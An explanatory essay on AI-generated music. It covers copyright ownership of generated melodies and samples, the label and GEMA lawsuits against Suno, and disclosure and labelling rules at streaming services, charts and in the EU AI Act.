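Imagine a songwriter who writes lyrics, picks four common chords and types both into a generator. The generator invents a tune, arranges the song for strings and organ, and sings it. A producer keeps the strings and organ, builds the chorus on two bars of separately generated imitation soul, and hires a singer to replace the vocal. Under the Office's approach, American law would probably treat the parts like this:

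| Part of the song | Composition | Recording | What a rival could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lyrics | Protected | The new singer's performance is protected | Only the title and theme |
| Human choice of four common chords | Probably unprotected | Protected only where a person plays them | The chord sequence |
| Generated tune | Unprotected | The new singer's performance is protected | The tune, with new words |
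| Generated arrangement | Unprotected | Unprotected, apart from creative edits | The parts and their generated sound |
| Generated vocal, later replaced | No effect on the lyrics | The old vocal is unprotected, the new one protected | The sound of the old voice, but not the words |
| Generated sample | Unprotected | Unprotected, apart from creative chopping | The original two bars |

Copyright gives the chords little protection, even though a human chose them. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Ed Sheeran that relied on a common chord progression and its rhythm.

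If an AI generator invents a song's melody, the most valuable part of the composition may have no owner, and re-recording it with a human singer doesn't change that. A songwriter who had hummed the tune into a phone before using the generator would own it. Lauren Christy put lyrics and chords into an AI system, as do the writers Michelle Lewis describes, but The Decoder's account doesn't explain where their melodies came from. Songwriters can't easily claim the combination of their words and a generated tune either. The Copyright Office generally won't register a combination of only two or three elements, and the congressional report it relies on gives words and music as an example of such a combination.

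A rival can't legally copy the finished record, because it contains a human vocal and the producer's editing. But the rival could take the generated strings from a passage where they play alone. The rival might also use stem separation to extract them from the rest of the song, though that requires copying the whole master first, which could infringe.

Replacing an AI-generated vocal with a human one works well because little of the generated vocal remains in the song. The Copyright Office accepts that a person can consult AI output while writing without losing any copyright, as long as the output doesn't end up in the work. But if the human singer copies notes that the generated voice improvised, some of the output does end up in the song, and a rival would be free to copy those notes too.

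A generated sample has the weakest copyright protection of any part of the song. Suno can promise a paying subscriber whatever rights it has in a track, but it can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. A producer who loops two generated bars unchanged probably can't stop another producer from taking them. Someone who cuts them into twenty pieces and builds a new riff has a much better claim, but only to the new pattern. In a rare first-hand account from a named producer, Yannick "Thurz" Koffi of Los Angeles told Scientific American that he and his collaborators use Suno to generate snippets in the styles of different eras, which they use in place of samples. How much of the music he owns depends on how much they rework the snippets.

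A song can still earn money despite these limits. Streaming services pay for plays without asking whether a human wrote the tune, so the missing copyright matters only when somebody copies the song or a buyer asks who owns it.

### What an applicant has to tell the Office

Copyright in human work begins when someone writes it down or records it, but an American owner has to register it before suing. Applicants must say what a human contributed and exclude any generated material that is more than minimal. For the imaginary song, an honest applicant would claim the lyrics, the new vocal and the producer's creative edits, and exclude the generated tune, arrangement and sample. The applicant shouldn't list Suno as a co-author. Someone who has already registered a song without disclosing the generated parts can correct the record with a supplementary registration.

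If an applicant leaves out the AI-generated parts, the Copyright Office can cancel the registration. A court can also disregard the registration, but only if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the registration had it known the truth. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that "knowingly" means the applicant was aware of the inaccuracy or willfully blind to it. This protects a singer who honestly didn't know a co-writer's melody came from Suno, but not the co-writer.

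The other condition, that the Office would have refused registration, is more open to argument. The Office would have refused a fully generated song. For the imaginary song, a rival could argue that the Office would have refused the claim as written, and the songwriter could reply that it would still have registered the lyrics. If the songwriter is right, the omission means losing only the claim to the parts that nobody owned anyway.

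*Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Copyright Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works whose applicants followed its AI guidance. The Office receives roughly half a million applications a year, so that is about 0.4 percent of the applications since March 2023. The figure includes books and pictures, and many uses of AI don't require disclosure. Even so, it is far below the 6 to 29 percent in the surveys of musicians' use of generators, so many applicants are probably leaving out AI use that they should disclose.

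### Whether the generator itself infringes

An AI company copies recordings when it trains a model, and the model may later produce something too close to an existing song. The company is responsible for the training, but a songwriter who releases an infringing song can be liable even without meaning to copy. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". A songwriter who uses a generator could copy a song without having heard it.

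The main American case about AI training is the suit that Universal, Sony and Warner filed against Suno in Boston in June 2024. Suno has admitted taking training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It argues that this was fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The labels argue that Suno's songs compete with the recordings it trained on, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*.

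The labels also object to how Suno got the recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that in August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV let the labels add a claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", which they say hides the address of the underlying media file. Suno replies that the law forbids bypassing controls on access but not controls on copying, and that anyone can watch YouTube. The labels might win this claim even if the training was fair use, because it concerns only how Suno obtained the music.

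Saylor refused to let Universal and Sony add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the case, because he wanted to decide fair use without further delay. The labels therefore filed another suit on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At the legal maximum of $150,000 per recording, the original suit could cost Suno $84 million and the new one about $9 billion, well above the company's $5.4 billion valuation. The labels also accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

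On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the new suit until it decides fair use in the original one. The same day, Saylor set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for the motions that could settle that question, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A fair-use ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists proposed class action against Suno* reports that Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, in a deal that included a license for Suno and the sale of Warner's concert-discovery service, Songkick. Udio reached deals with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner in November. Planet Money reports that Universal lets its artists choose whether to allow training on their music. Sony is still suing Udio, and Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music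 Generator* describes a further New York suit over thousands more recordings.

### The German ruling

GEMA, a royalty society that represents songwriters, won a much broader victory in Germany on 31 July 2026, when the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favor in its case against Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) lists the six songs in the case, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5".

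The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training of Suno's model, in the model itself, in offering it to the public, and in its outputs. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but still contains the song. Suno had argued that the outputs resulted mainly from GEMA's own prompts, according to the law firm CMS. The court also rejected American fair use as a defense, before any American court had decided whether it protects Suno. Suno must disclose its revenue and pay damages that the court has yet to set, but it can still appeal.

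GEMA could challenge the outputs because it sued over compositions, and a newly generated performance of "Forever Young" still uses the composition, just as a replayed sample does. The American labels sued over recordings, and US law lets anyone imitate a recording as long as they don't copy its actual sounds. This is probably why Universal and Sony aren't currently alleging that Suno's outputs infringe, although they reserved the right to do so if evidence shows that the outputs contain parts of their recordings. A producer of retro samples is therefore fairly safe imitating the sound of a 1971 soul record, but not reproducing its melody.

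### What a ruling would mean for released songs

If Suno wins on fair use, its training will have been lawful, but the melodies it generates will still have no human author. Even then, a songwriter could lose a lawsuit over a generated chorus that matches an existing song.

If Suno loses, it could owe enormous damages, and the court might restrict its models. But songs made with Suno wouldn't automatically become illegal. Anyone trying to stop a released song would still have to show that it copied a particular work. A ruling that lets AI companies train for free would give them less reason to pay labels for future licenses.

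Other cases come closer to released music. In August, Saylor let most of the copyright claims in a suit by independent artists continue, although Suno argued that the artists hadn't identified outputs substantially similar to their songs (MLex, 2026, *Suno narrows AI music claims in US*). In November, owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued Suno (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*). Both complaints give examples of allegedly infringing outputs, and the Presley complaint also alleges that Suno replicated his voice (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*). The Chicks and 15 other artists joined a separate class action over voices and likenesses that month, after a judge refused to dismiss it (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*).

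These lawsuits may also produce evidence that others can use against songwriters. Someone who claims that a hit copied their song usually has to show that the hit's writer had access to the original. If court records establish that Suno trained on a song, the song's owner might argue that a songwriter who used Suno had access to it that way. Whether a court would accept this argument is an open question.

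The licensing deals only partly reduce the risk. Warner can't license a melody that belongs to someone else, and many songs already on streaming services came from Suno models that predate the deal.

### Promises in contracts

When songwriters sign a song over to a publisher, they typically promise that it is original, that they own all of it and that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. They also agree to cover the publisher's losses if any of these promises is false. Songwriters who use a generated melody can break the promise of ownership as soon as they sign, even if nobody ever sues. They can't fully check whether the song infringes, because Suno hasn't disclosed which recordings it trained on. A producer who delivers a master with a generated sample usually makes similar promises to the label.

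ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada, which collect songwriters' royalties, announced in October 2025 that they accept partly AI-generated compositions but not wholly AI-generated ones. A writer who contributed real lyrics can therefore disclose the use of AI and still register the song, but someone who typed only a prompt has to conceal that to collect royalties through these societies.

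Film and television productions may be harder to satisfy because they usually need insurance against copyright claims, which depends on clear records of who owns the music. Chris Castle argues in Music Tech Policy's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026) that AI tracks make these records unreliable and shift the risk from the AI company to the production. He says that people who pitch these tracks to music supervisors, who choose and license a production's songs, identify only some of them as AI and misrepresent most of the others, for example by using aliases. Castle gives no figures and is a fierce critic of AI companies, so "most" may be an exaggeration.

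Castle also rejects the comparison with hip-hop samples in the early 1990s, because a producer could usually clear an old record with its identifiable owners, but a supervisor can't find out whose music influenced a Suno track. This argument goes too far if it implies that every artist in the training data has a claim on every output. Even Universal and Sony don't currently allege that. But an insurer has to consider the cost of defending a production even against a weak claim, as well as the chance of losing.

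These demands initially give songwriters a reason not to disclose AI use. A songwriter who discloses a generated melody may lose the sale immediately, because the publisher can't buy exclusive rights in it and a music supervisor can choose a safer song.

Hiding the use of a generator can cause legal trouble once a song is a hit. Suppose the imaginary song succeeds and an advertiser uses its tune without paying. The songwriter would have to sue, and the advertiser's lawyers could demand drafts, phone recordings and the songwriter's Suno account history. If these show that the generator invented the tune, the songwriter could lose the claim to it and possibly the registration, and the publisher might want its money back. Someone who has hidden a generated melody may therefore decide not to sue. A dated phone recording of the tune, made before anyone opened a generator, would avoid most of this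 trouble, so the publishers who want to go back to work tapes have a sound legal reason to ask for them.

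## What has to be disclosed, to whom, and whether it should be

According to The Decoder, the major labels rely on an "honor system", so a label learns about an AI-generated part only if a musician mentions it. The usual promises in contracts don't change this, because a musician can promise that a recording is original without explaining how it was made. Someone who sincerely believes that a Suno subscription makes them the owner of what it generates could sign such a promise without thinking of the generator.

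### Where the information gets lost

A producer might build a track on a generated organ loop. The project file may show where the loop came from, but the finished audio file doesn't. The producer sends that file to a label, which sends it to a distributor, a company that delivers recordings and their credits to streaming services. The services report plays to the chart compilers and show the credits to listeners. Listeners can learn from the credits that the organ was generated only if everyone in this chain passes that information on. If each of the four handoffs preserved 80 percent of disclosures, a figure invented for illustration, only 41 percent would reach listeners.

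Information about AI use is first lost when nobody asks the producer for it. There is no disclosure form, for example, when a star texts a songwriter. But users of LabelRadar, a site where musicians submit tracks to labels, must say whether they created most of a track with generative AI, some of it or none. The site uses the answer to match tracks with labels' preferences. It may scan submissions, and it can warn or suspend people who repeatedly or seriously misrepresent their tracks.

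Some distributors also ask musicians about their use of AI. Offstep's *Understanding AI Usage Levels in Music Creation* tells musicians to declare how much AI they used and warns that automated checks may test the answer. The distributor Believe and its self-release service TuneCore automatically block tracks made even partly on what they call unlicensed "pirate studios", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. This gives musicians who used such a service a strong reason not to disclose it.

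In September 2025, Digital Data Exchange (DDEX), which sets the format for messages between labels, distributors and streaming services, added fields for disclosing AI use. Interspace Music reports that DDEX chose separate fields for vocals, instruments, composition and post-production over a single yes-or-no checkbox. The standard doesn't require anyone to fill them in. Musicians can't enter the information on Spotify themselves, so they depend on their distributor having added the fields.

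The law firm Venable (2026) proposes that music technology companies map these handoffs and test whether disclosures survive them. It also points out that a label on a track doesn't prove that a singer authorized an imitation of their voice, so somebody has to keep a record of the permission too.

### What the streaming services do

Spotify is testing "AI credits" with a limited group of distributors and labels, which can add one for any role that AI performed in full, such as lyricist, vocalist or instrumentalist. A guitarist who plays half a solo and generates the rest therefore has no role to declare. The credits are optional and appear only in the mobile app, in the song credits and on the screen for the current song.

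Since September 2026, Spotify has also put an "AI Persona" badge on artists who don't appear to be real people. Creators can declare this themselves, but NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that Spotify also reviews profiles on its own initiative. The badge concerns the artist's identity, not the music, so a real singer who used Suno to generate every note wouldn't get one. Telecompaper's *Spotify to roll out labels for AI-generated artists* reports that Spotify excludes these personas from its recommendations by default.

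In March 2026, Apple Music introduced "transparency tags" that labels and distributors can apply to the recording, composition, artwork or video. MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting* describes the tags as voluntary at launch, although Apple plans to require them for future deliveries. The tags apply when a "material portion" of the content is AI-generated, according to the news aggregator Briefly. TechYes' *Apple music ai transparency tags launch* (2026) reports that Apple leaves others to decide what qualifies.

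Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, argues that labels should take responsibility because they deal directly with artists and producers. According to iPhone in Canada's *Labels Must Disclose AI-Generated Songs on Apple Music* (2026), a label that fails to tag a plainly synthetic track damages trust but doesn't face a fine. AI Productivity's *Apple Music Launches Mandatory AI Transparency Tags for New Content* (2026) also calls this an honor system. If the labels also take their producers' word, Apple's tags depend on the honesty of both producers and labels.

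Deezer runs its own detector instead of relying on declarations. It tags the tracks it identifies as fully generated and keeps them out of its recommendations. Musicians can still avoid the tag by using AI for only part of a song, which the detector isn't designed to find. Music Business Worldwide reports similar tagging at two smaller services, Qobuz and TIDAL, and TIDAL's policy also stops fully generated tracks from earning royalties.

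In January 2026 Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music generated wholly or in substantial part by AI. It asked users to report suspicious tracks and reserved the right to remove music on suspicion alone. This puts releases at risk of removal if the artist hid the use of AI or if human-made recordings sound generated.

### Breaking Rust, Xania Monet and the charts

In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. In *AI Song Tops Billboard Chart*, Saving Country Music puts the number of downloads needed at only 3,000 to 4,000 and suspects that somebody manipulated the sales. Billboard itself had identified AI songs on its charts and continued to rank them.

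Billboard treated Xania Monet the same way. Besides succeeding on the sales charts, she was the first AI artist on its Adult R&B Airplay chart, according to AI in Arabia's *AI Artists are Topping the Charts Weekly*. Airplay is harder to buy than a few thousand downloads, because radio stations have to choose the song. The radio company iHeartMedia decided not to play AI-generated music, and Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, accused it of "gatekeeping". Willie "Prophet" Stiggers of the Black Music Action Coalition, in the same discussion, wanted AI acts kept off the charts that rank humans. He also wanted labels like the parental advisory stickers on albums. Saving Country Music recounted their dispute in *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* and complained in December 2025 that Billboard still had no policy on AI songs.

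Billboard has since relied on Deezer's detection tool to identify AI-generated songs. "Rubberz" still reached the Hot 100 in the summer of 2026, and a Miami Herald column that year was still urging Billboard to exclude AI acts. Luminate (2026), which supplies Billboard's data, announced in August that it could label fully generated songs, using Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know" as an example. It had not yet made the labels visible to its customers, and it warned them that a song without one might still be AI-generated.

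The record companies want stricter chart rules. On 10 July 2026 several trade groups, including the international body IFPI and the American RIAA, announced two voluntary labels, described in IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026). "AI-Generated" covers recordings in which AI produced all or the primary portion of the creative elements, for example the lead vocal or a "key instrumental performance". "AI-Assisted" covers recordings in which humans performed the lead vocal and main instruments but AI supplied some other expressive element. Neither label applies to AI-written lyrics or melodies, a gap that Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticizes.

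Later that month IFPI (2026) published principles for official charts. Under these principles, a recording made with generative AI should chart only if it is substantially human-made and comes from authorized AI services, there is no suspicion of manipulated streams, and consumers are told about the AI. IFPI applied the principles to the charts it runs and is working with more than 20 other charts. Its list of charts includes neither Billboard nor the main British chart.

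Australia's chart has the most detailed written rule on this. In August 2026, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) changed its code to make a track ineligible if AI generated all or the primary portion of its creative elements. Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts* reports that a generated lead vocal disqualifies a song, while AI backing vocals under a human lead don't. The rule would exclude both Breaking Rust and Xania Monet, even though a human wrote Monet's lyrics.

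The company that submits a track also supplies the information about it. The decision is based on a self-declaration rather than a detector, according to Interspace Music's *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Finds 31% of Artists Deny AI Use*. ARIA's code (2026) requires suppliers to be honest, take reasonable care over accuracy and answer questions. If ARIA finds a track ineligible, it can remove it from past charts, withdraw gold and platinum certifications and ask for a number-one award back. Artists can contest an exclusion with evidence.

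The code also lets ARIA exclude recordings that don't comply with an industry labeling standard, so artists who want to chart in Australia may have to use labels that are otherwise voluntary. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) predicted this effect of IFPI's principles. It also noted that a chart can't enforce the requirement to use authorized AI services unless artists say which services they used. Fortune (2026) lists that requirement among the Australian rules, but Music Business Worldwide reports that ARIA has left it out for now because licensing is changing quickly.

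The Recording Academy has barred works with no human authorship from the Grammys since 2023. Its rules that year also required the human contribution to match the award category, so a performance award requires a meaningful human performance. We Rave You's *Recording Academy addresses AI concerns in its new guidelines* (2026) describes the current test as a "significant human creative contribution". Saving Country Music reports that the Academy asked everyone who entered the 2026 awards whether AI was involved. In 1990, long before AI was a concern, the Academy revoked Milli Vanilli's Grammy for best new artist because the duo had concealed that they did not sing on their own album.

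### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these rules with the force of law. It requires companies like Suno to mark generated audio in a form that software can read, and it requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to say that AI made it. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A vocal that listeners take for a particular real singer could therefore need a label, but an invented voice probably doesn't.

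The Act's labeling rules took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. An amendment in July gave companies with generators already on the market a few more months to add the machine-readable marks. eWeek lists clearly artistic content among the exemptions, but the Act still requires artists to disclose a deepfake in such a work, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act requires nothing of songwriters in most cases of hidden use.

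### Five songs under the same rules

The table shows which of five hypothetical musicians each rule would affect, assuming that everyone answers truthfully. The first removes hiss from a vocal with AI. The second sings lyrics that an AI wrote. The third, a country singer, re-records a song whose demo came from Suno, though people wrote the words and melody. The fourth, a producer, chops up a generated soul sample. The fifth, a pop act, releases a song with a generated lead vocal over human instruments. Some of the rules are vague, so several entries are interpretations.

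| Rule | Noise removal | AI lyrics | Re-recorded AI demo | Chopped generated sample | Generated lead vocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDEX fields, optional | Possibly, as post-production | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spotify credits, optional | No | Yes, if AI wrote them all | No | Only if AI performed a whole role | Yes |
| Apple tags | No | Yes, if material | No | Yes, if material | Yes |
| Deezer's detector | No | No | No | Unreliable | Unreliable over human instruments |
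| Bandcamp's ban | No | Unclear | No | If substantial | Probably |
| IFPI and RIAA labels, voluntary | No | No | No | "AI-Assisted" or "AI-Generated" | "AI-Generated" |
| ARIA charts | Eligible | Probably eligible | Eligible | Ineligible if it is a key part | Ineligible |
| Grammys | Eligible | Eligible with enough human work | Eligible | Eligible with enough human work | Not for the vocal performance |
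| EU labeling duty for the musician | No | No | No | Only if it passes for a real performer | Only if it passes for a real singer |

None of the rules covers the re-recorded demo, the use with the best evidence. If the generator had also supplied the melody, DDEX's and Apple's rules would cover it, since both provide for AI in the composition. Labels for AI in the recording and Deezer's detector would still miss it.

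Chopped samples are the hardest case to classify. If a generated loop carries the whole beat, it seems to count as a "key instrumental performance", which would make the song AI-Generated even if a human raps throughout. ARIA would have to exclude it. If Young Guru's "more than half" figure were right, and most of those samples were that prominent, a large part of sample-based hip-hop would be ineligible in Australia. But ARIA also accepts AI drum machines and AI instrument sounds that a person plays, and a producer who triggers chopped organ chords from a pad could argue that this is the same.

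### Should musicians tell the public?

The usual argument for public disclosure has four premises:

- Listeners care whether people made the music they hear.
- They can't reliably tell by listening.
- When a musician says nothing, they assume that people made it, so silence misleads them.
- The musicians whose recordings trained the generator have a claim to acknowledgment.

If these premises are true, a musician who uses a generator on a released song seems to owe the public an explanation, but each premise is open to objection.

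Many of the people Luminate surveyed were indifferent, and Saving Country Music's editor, who campaigns for disclosure, concedes in a reader discussion that most consumers don't think about where their music comes from. The site's position is that people who do care should be able to choose, as they can with food ingredients or explicit lyrics. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* notes that advisory stickers for such lyrics are more than 35 years old. The comparison works fairly well, because most adults ignore these stickers without losing anything. But it supports making the information available to those who look for it, not interrupting everyone else.

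Listeners might mind hidden AI use even if they can't hear it. Many want to support a particular musician, or believe that the singer lived through the story in the song, and they can be wrong about these things without hearing anything amiss. Their inability to tell would be a convincing argument against disclosure if they valued only the sound, since a listener would then arguably lose nothing by not knowing that a guitar part was generated.

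The most serious objection to disclosure is that musicians have always kept quiet about their methods. Producers tune vocals with Auto-Tune without announcing it. In the 1960s, anonymous session players performed on many records by famous bands, and some stars still use ghostwriters. Listeners who know this shouldn't take silence as a promise that the person on the cover did everything.

Music Business Worldwide quotes ARIA as saying, "A human using tools is one thing. A performance without a human is another." This separates Auto-Tune from a generated singer, but not a generated organ from a drum machine, which also performs without a drummer. A better test is what listeners of a genre take for granted. Few pop fans assume that the singer played the bass, but nearly all assume that somebody sang. Milli Vanilli's fans felt cheated over the singing, not over who had programmed the drums. In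 rap, where fans expect performers to write their own verses, even a human ghostwriter can cause a scandal. It also matters to other musicians that ghostwriters and session players agreed to the work and were paid for it, which isn't true of a generator.

Not disclosing AI use is most clearly misleading when a generator replaces the performance an artist is known for. It is hardly misleading when AI was used only to remove hiss or make a demo that was later discarded. AI lyrics are somewhere in between, and probably matter more for a singer-songwriter than for a dance act.

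The premise about training has some public support. AI Musicpreneur (2026), a newsletter, cites an IFPI publication in which 69 percent of fans oppose unauthorized AI training. IFPI represents companies that want AI firms to pay them, so its choice of question calls for some caution. Even if the musicians have a claim, an "AI-Assisted" icon neither names nor pays them, and their dispute is mainly with the company that copied their recordings. Naming the generator would help more, because a listener or chart compiler could then check whether it had a license. None of the public labels described here requires that, so this premise supports a different kind of disclosure from the one the industry has designed.

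According to the law firm Bird & Bird, Spotify argues that AI use isn't a yes-or-no matter, and that labels which discourage listening could unfairly prejudice artists who use AI for part of their work. The experiments on trust and disclosure suggest that this worry is reasonable. An "AI-Assisted" icon would look the same on a song with three seconds of generated strings and on one full of generated backing vocals. Credits for each role are fairer, but only if listeners read them.

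The other objection is that labels put honest musicians at a disadvantage. A listener who avoids labeled songs skips the acts that disclosed their use of AI, and may well play a song whose makers hid theirs. Chart rules create the same problem, since Xania Monet's openness makes her easy to exclude, while someone who layers a real voice over a generated one can declare the track human.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that this is a reason to make it compulsory and to punish false declarations, as ARIA can. Compulsion would help only if somebody checks the declarations. Otherwise, people who now stay silent could lie instead, and honest people would be no better off. The generators' own records would be a better check than a detector. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’* reports that Suno supports transparency in principle, and Luminate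 is in talks with AI music companies about receiving data as users generate songs. These records would work mainly for tracks released more or less as generated, because two bars cut from a generated track would be much harder to match.

### Telling business partners

Most of these objections are much weaker when the person asking is a publisher, a label or a co-writer. A publisher who buys a song needs to know who owns it, and has a right to an answer whether or not they care about authenticity. The information can stay confidential, so the songwriter doesn't face public prejudice against AI. These business partners can also ask for details that wouldn't fit on an icon, such as which notes came from the generator, and check them against project files.

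The public and publishers also need to know different things. When a demo with a generated melody is re-recorded, the public hears a wholly human performance, but the publisher may be left with a tune that nobody owns. A generated backing vocal may interest fans without affecting who owns the composition. Co-writers perhaps have the strongest claim to disclosure, because they agree how to divide a song before anyone sells it, and one writer's undisclosed use of a generated melody can reduce what all of them own. Singers also need to know, if only to answer interviewers truthfully.

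A songwriter who privately discloses AI use may lose the sale, and a label could also use the admission to bargain for a lower fee, even when the generated part was trivial. Songwriters with little bargaining power would suffer most. But these partners are paying for something specific and usually make promises about it to others, so the songwriter's wish for secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold the information from them than from a stranger who streams the song.

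A label could replace most of its honor system with a one-page form for each song, asking every contributor which generator they used, if any, what it supplied, and whether any of that sound or melody is still in the release. Some people would lie, but if a co-writer had used Suno and just hadn't thought to mention it, the singer would find out before the record came out.
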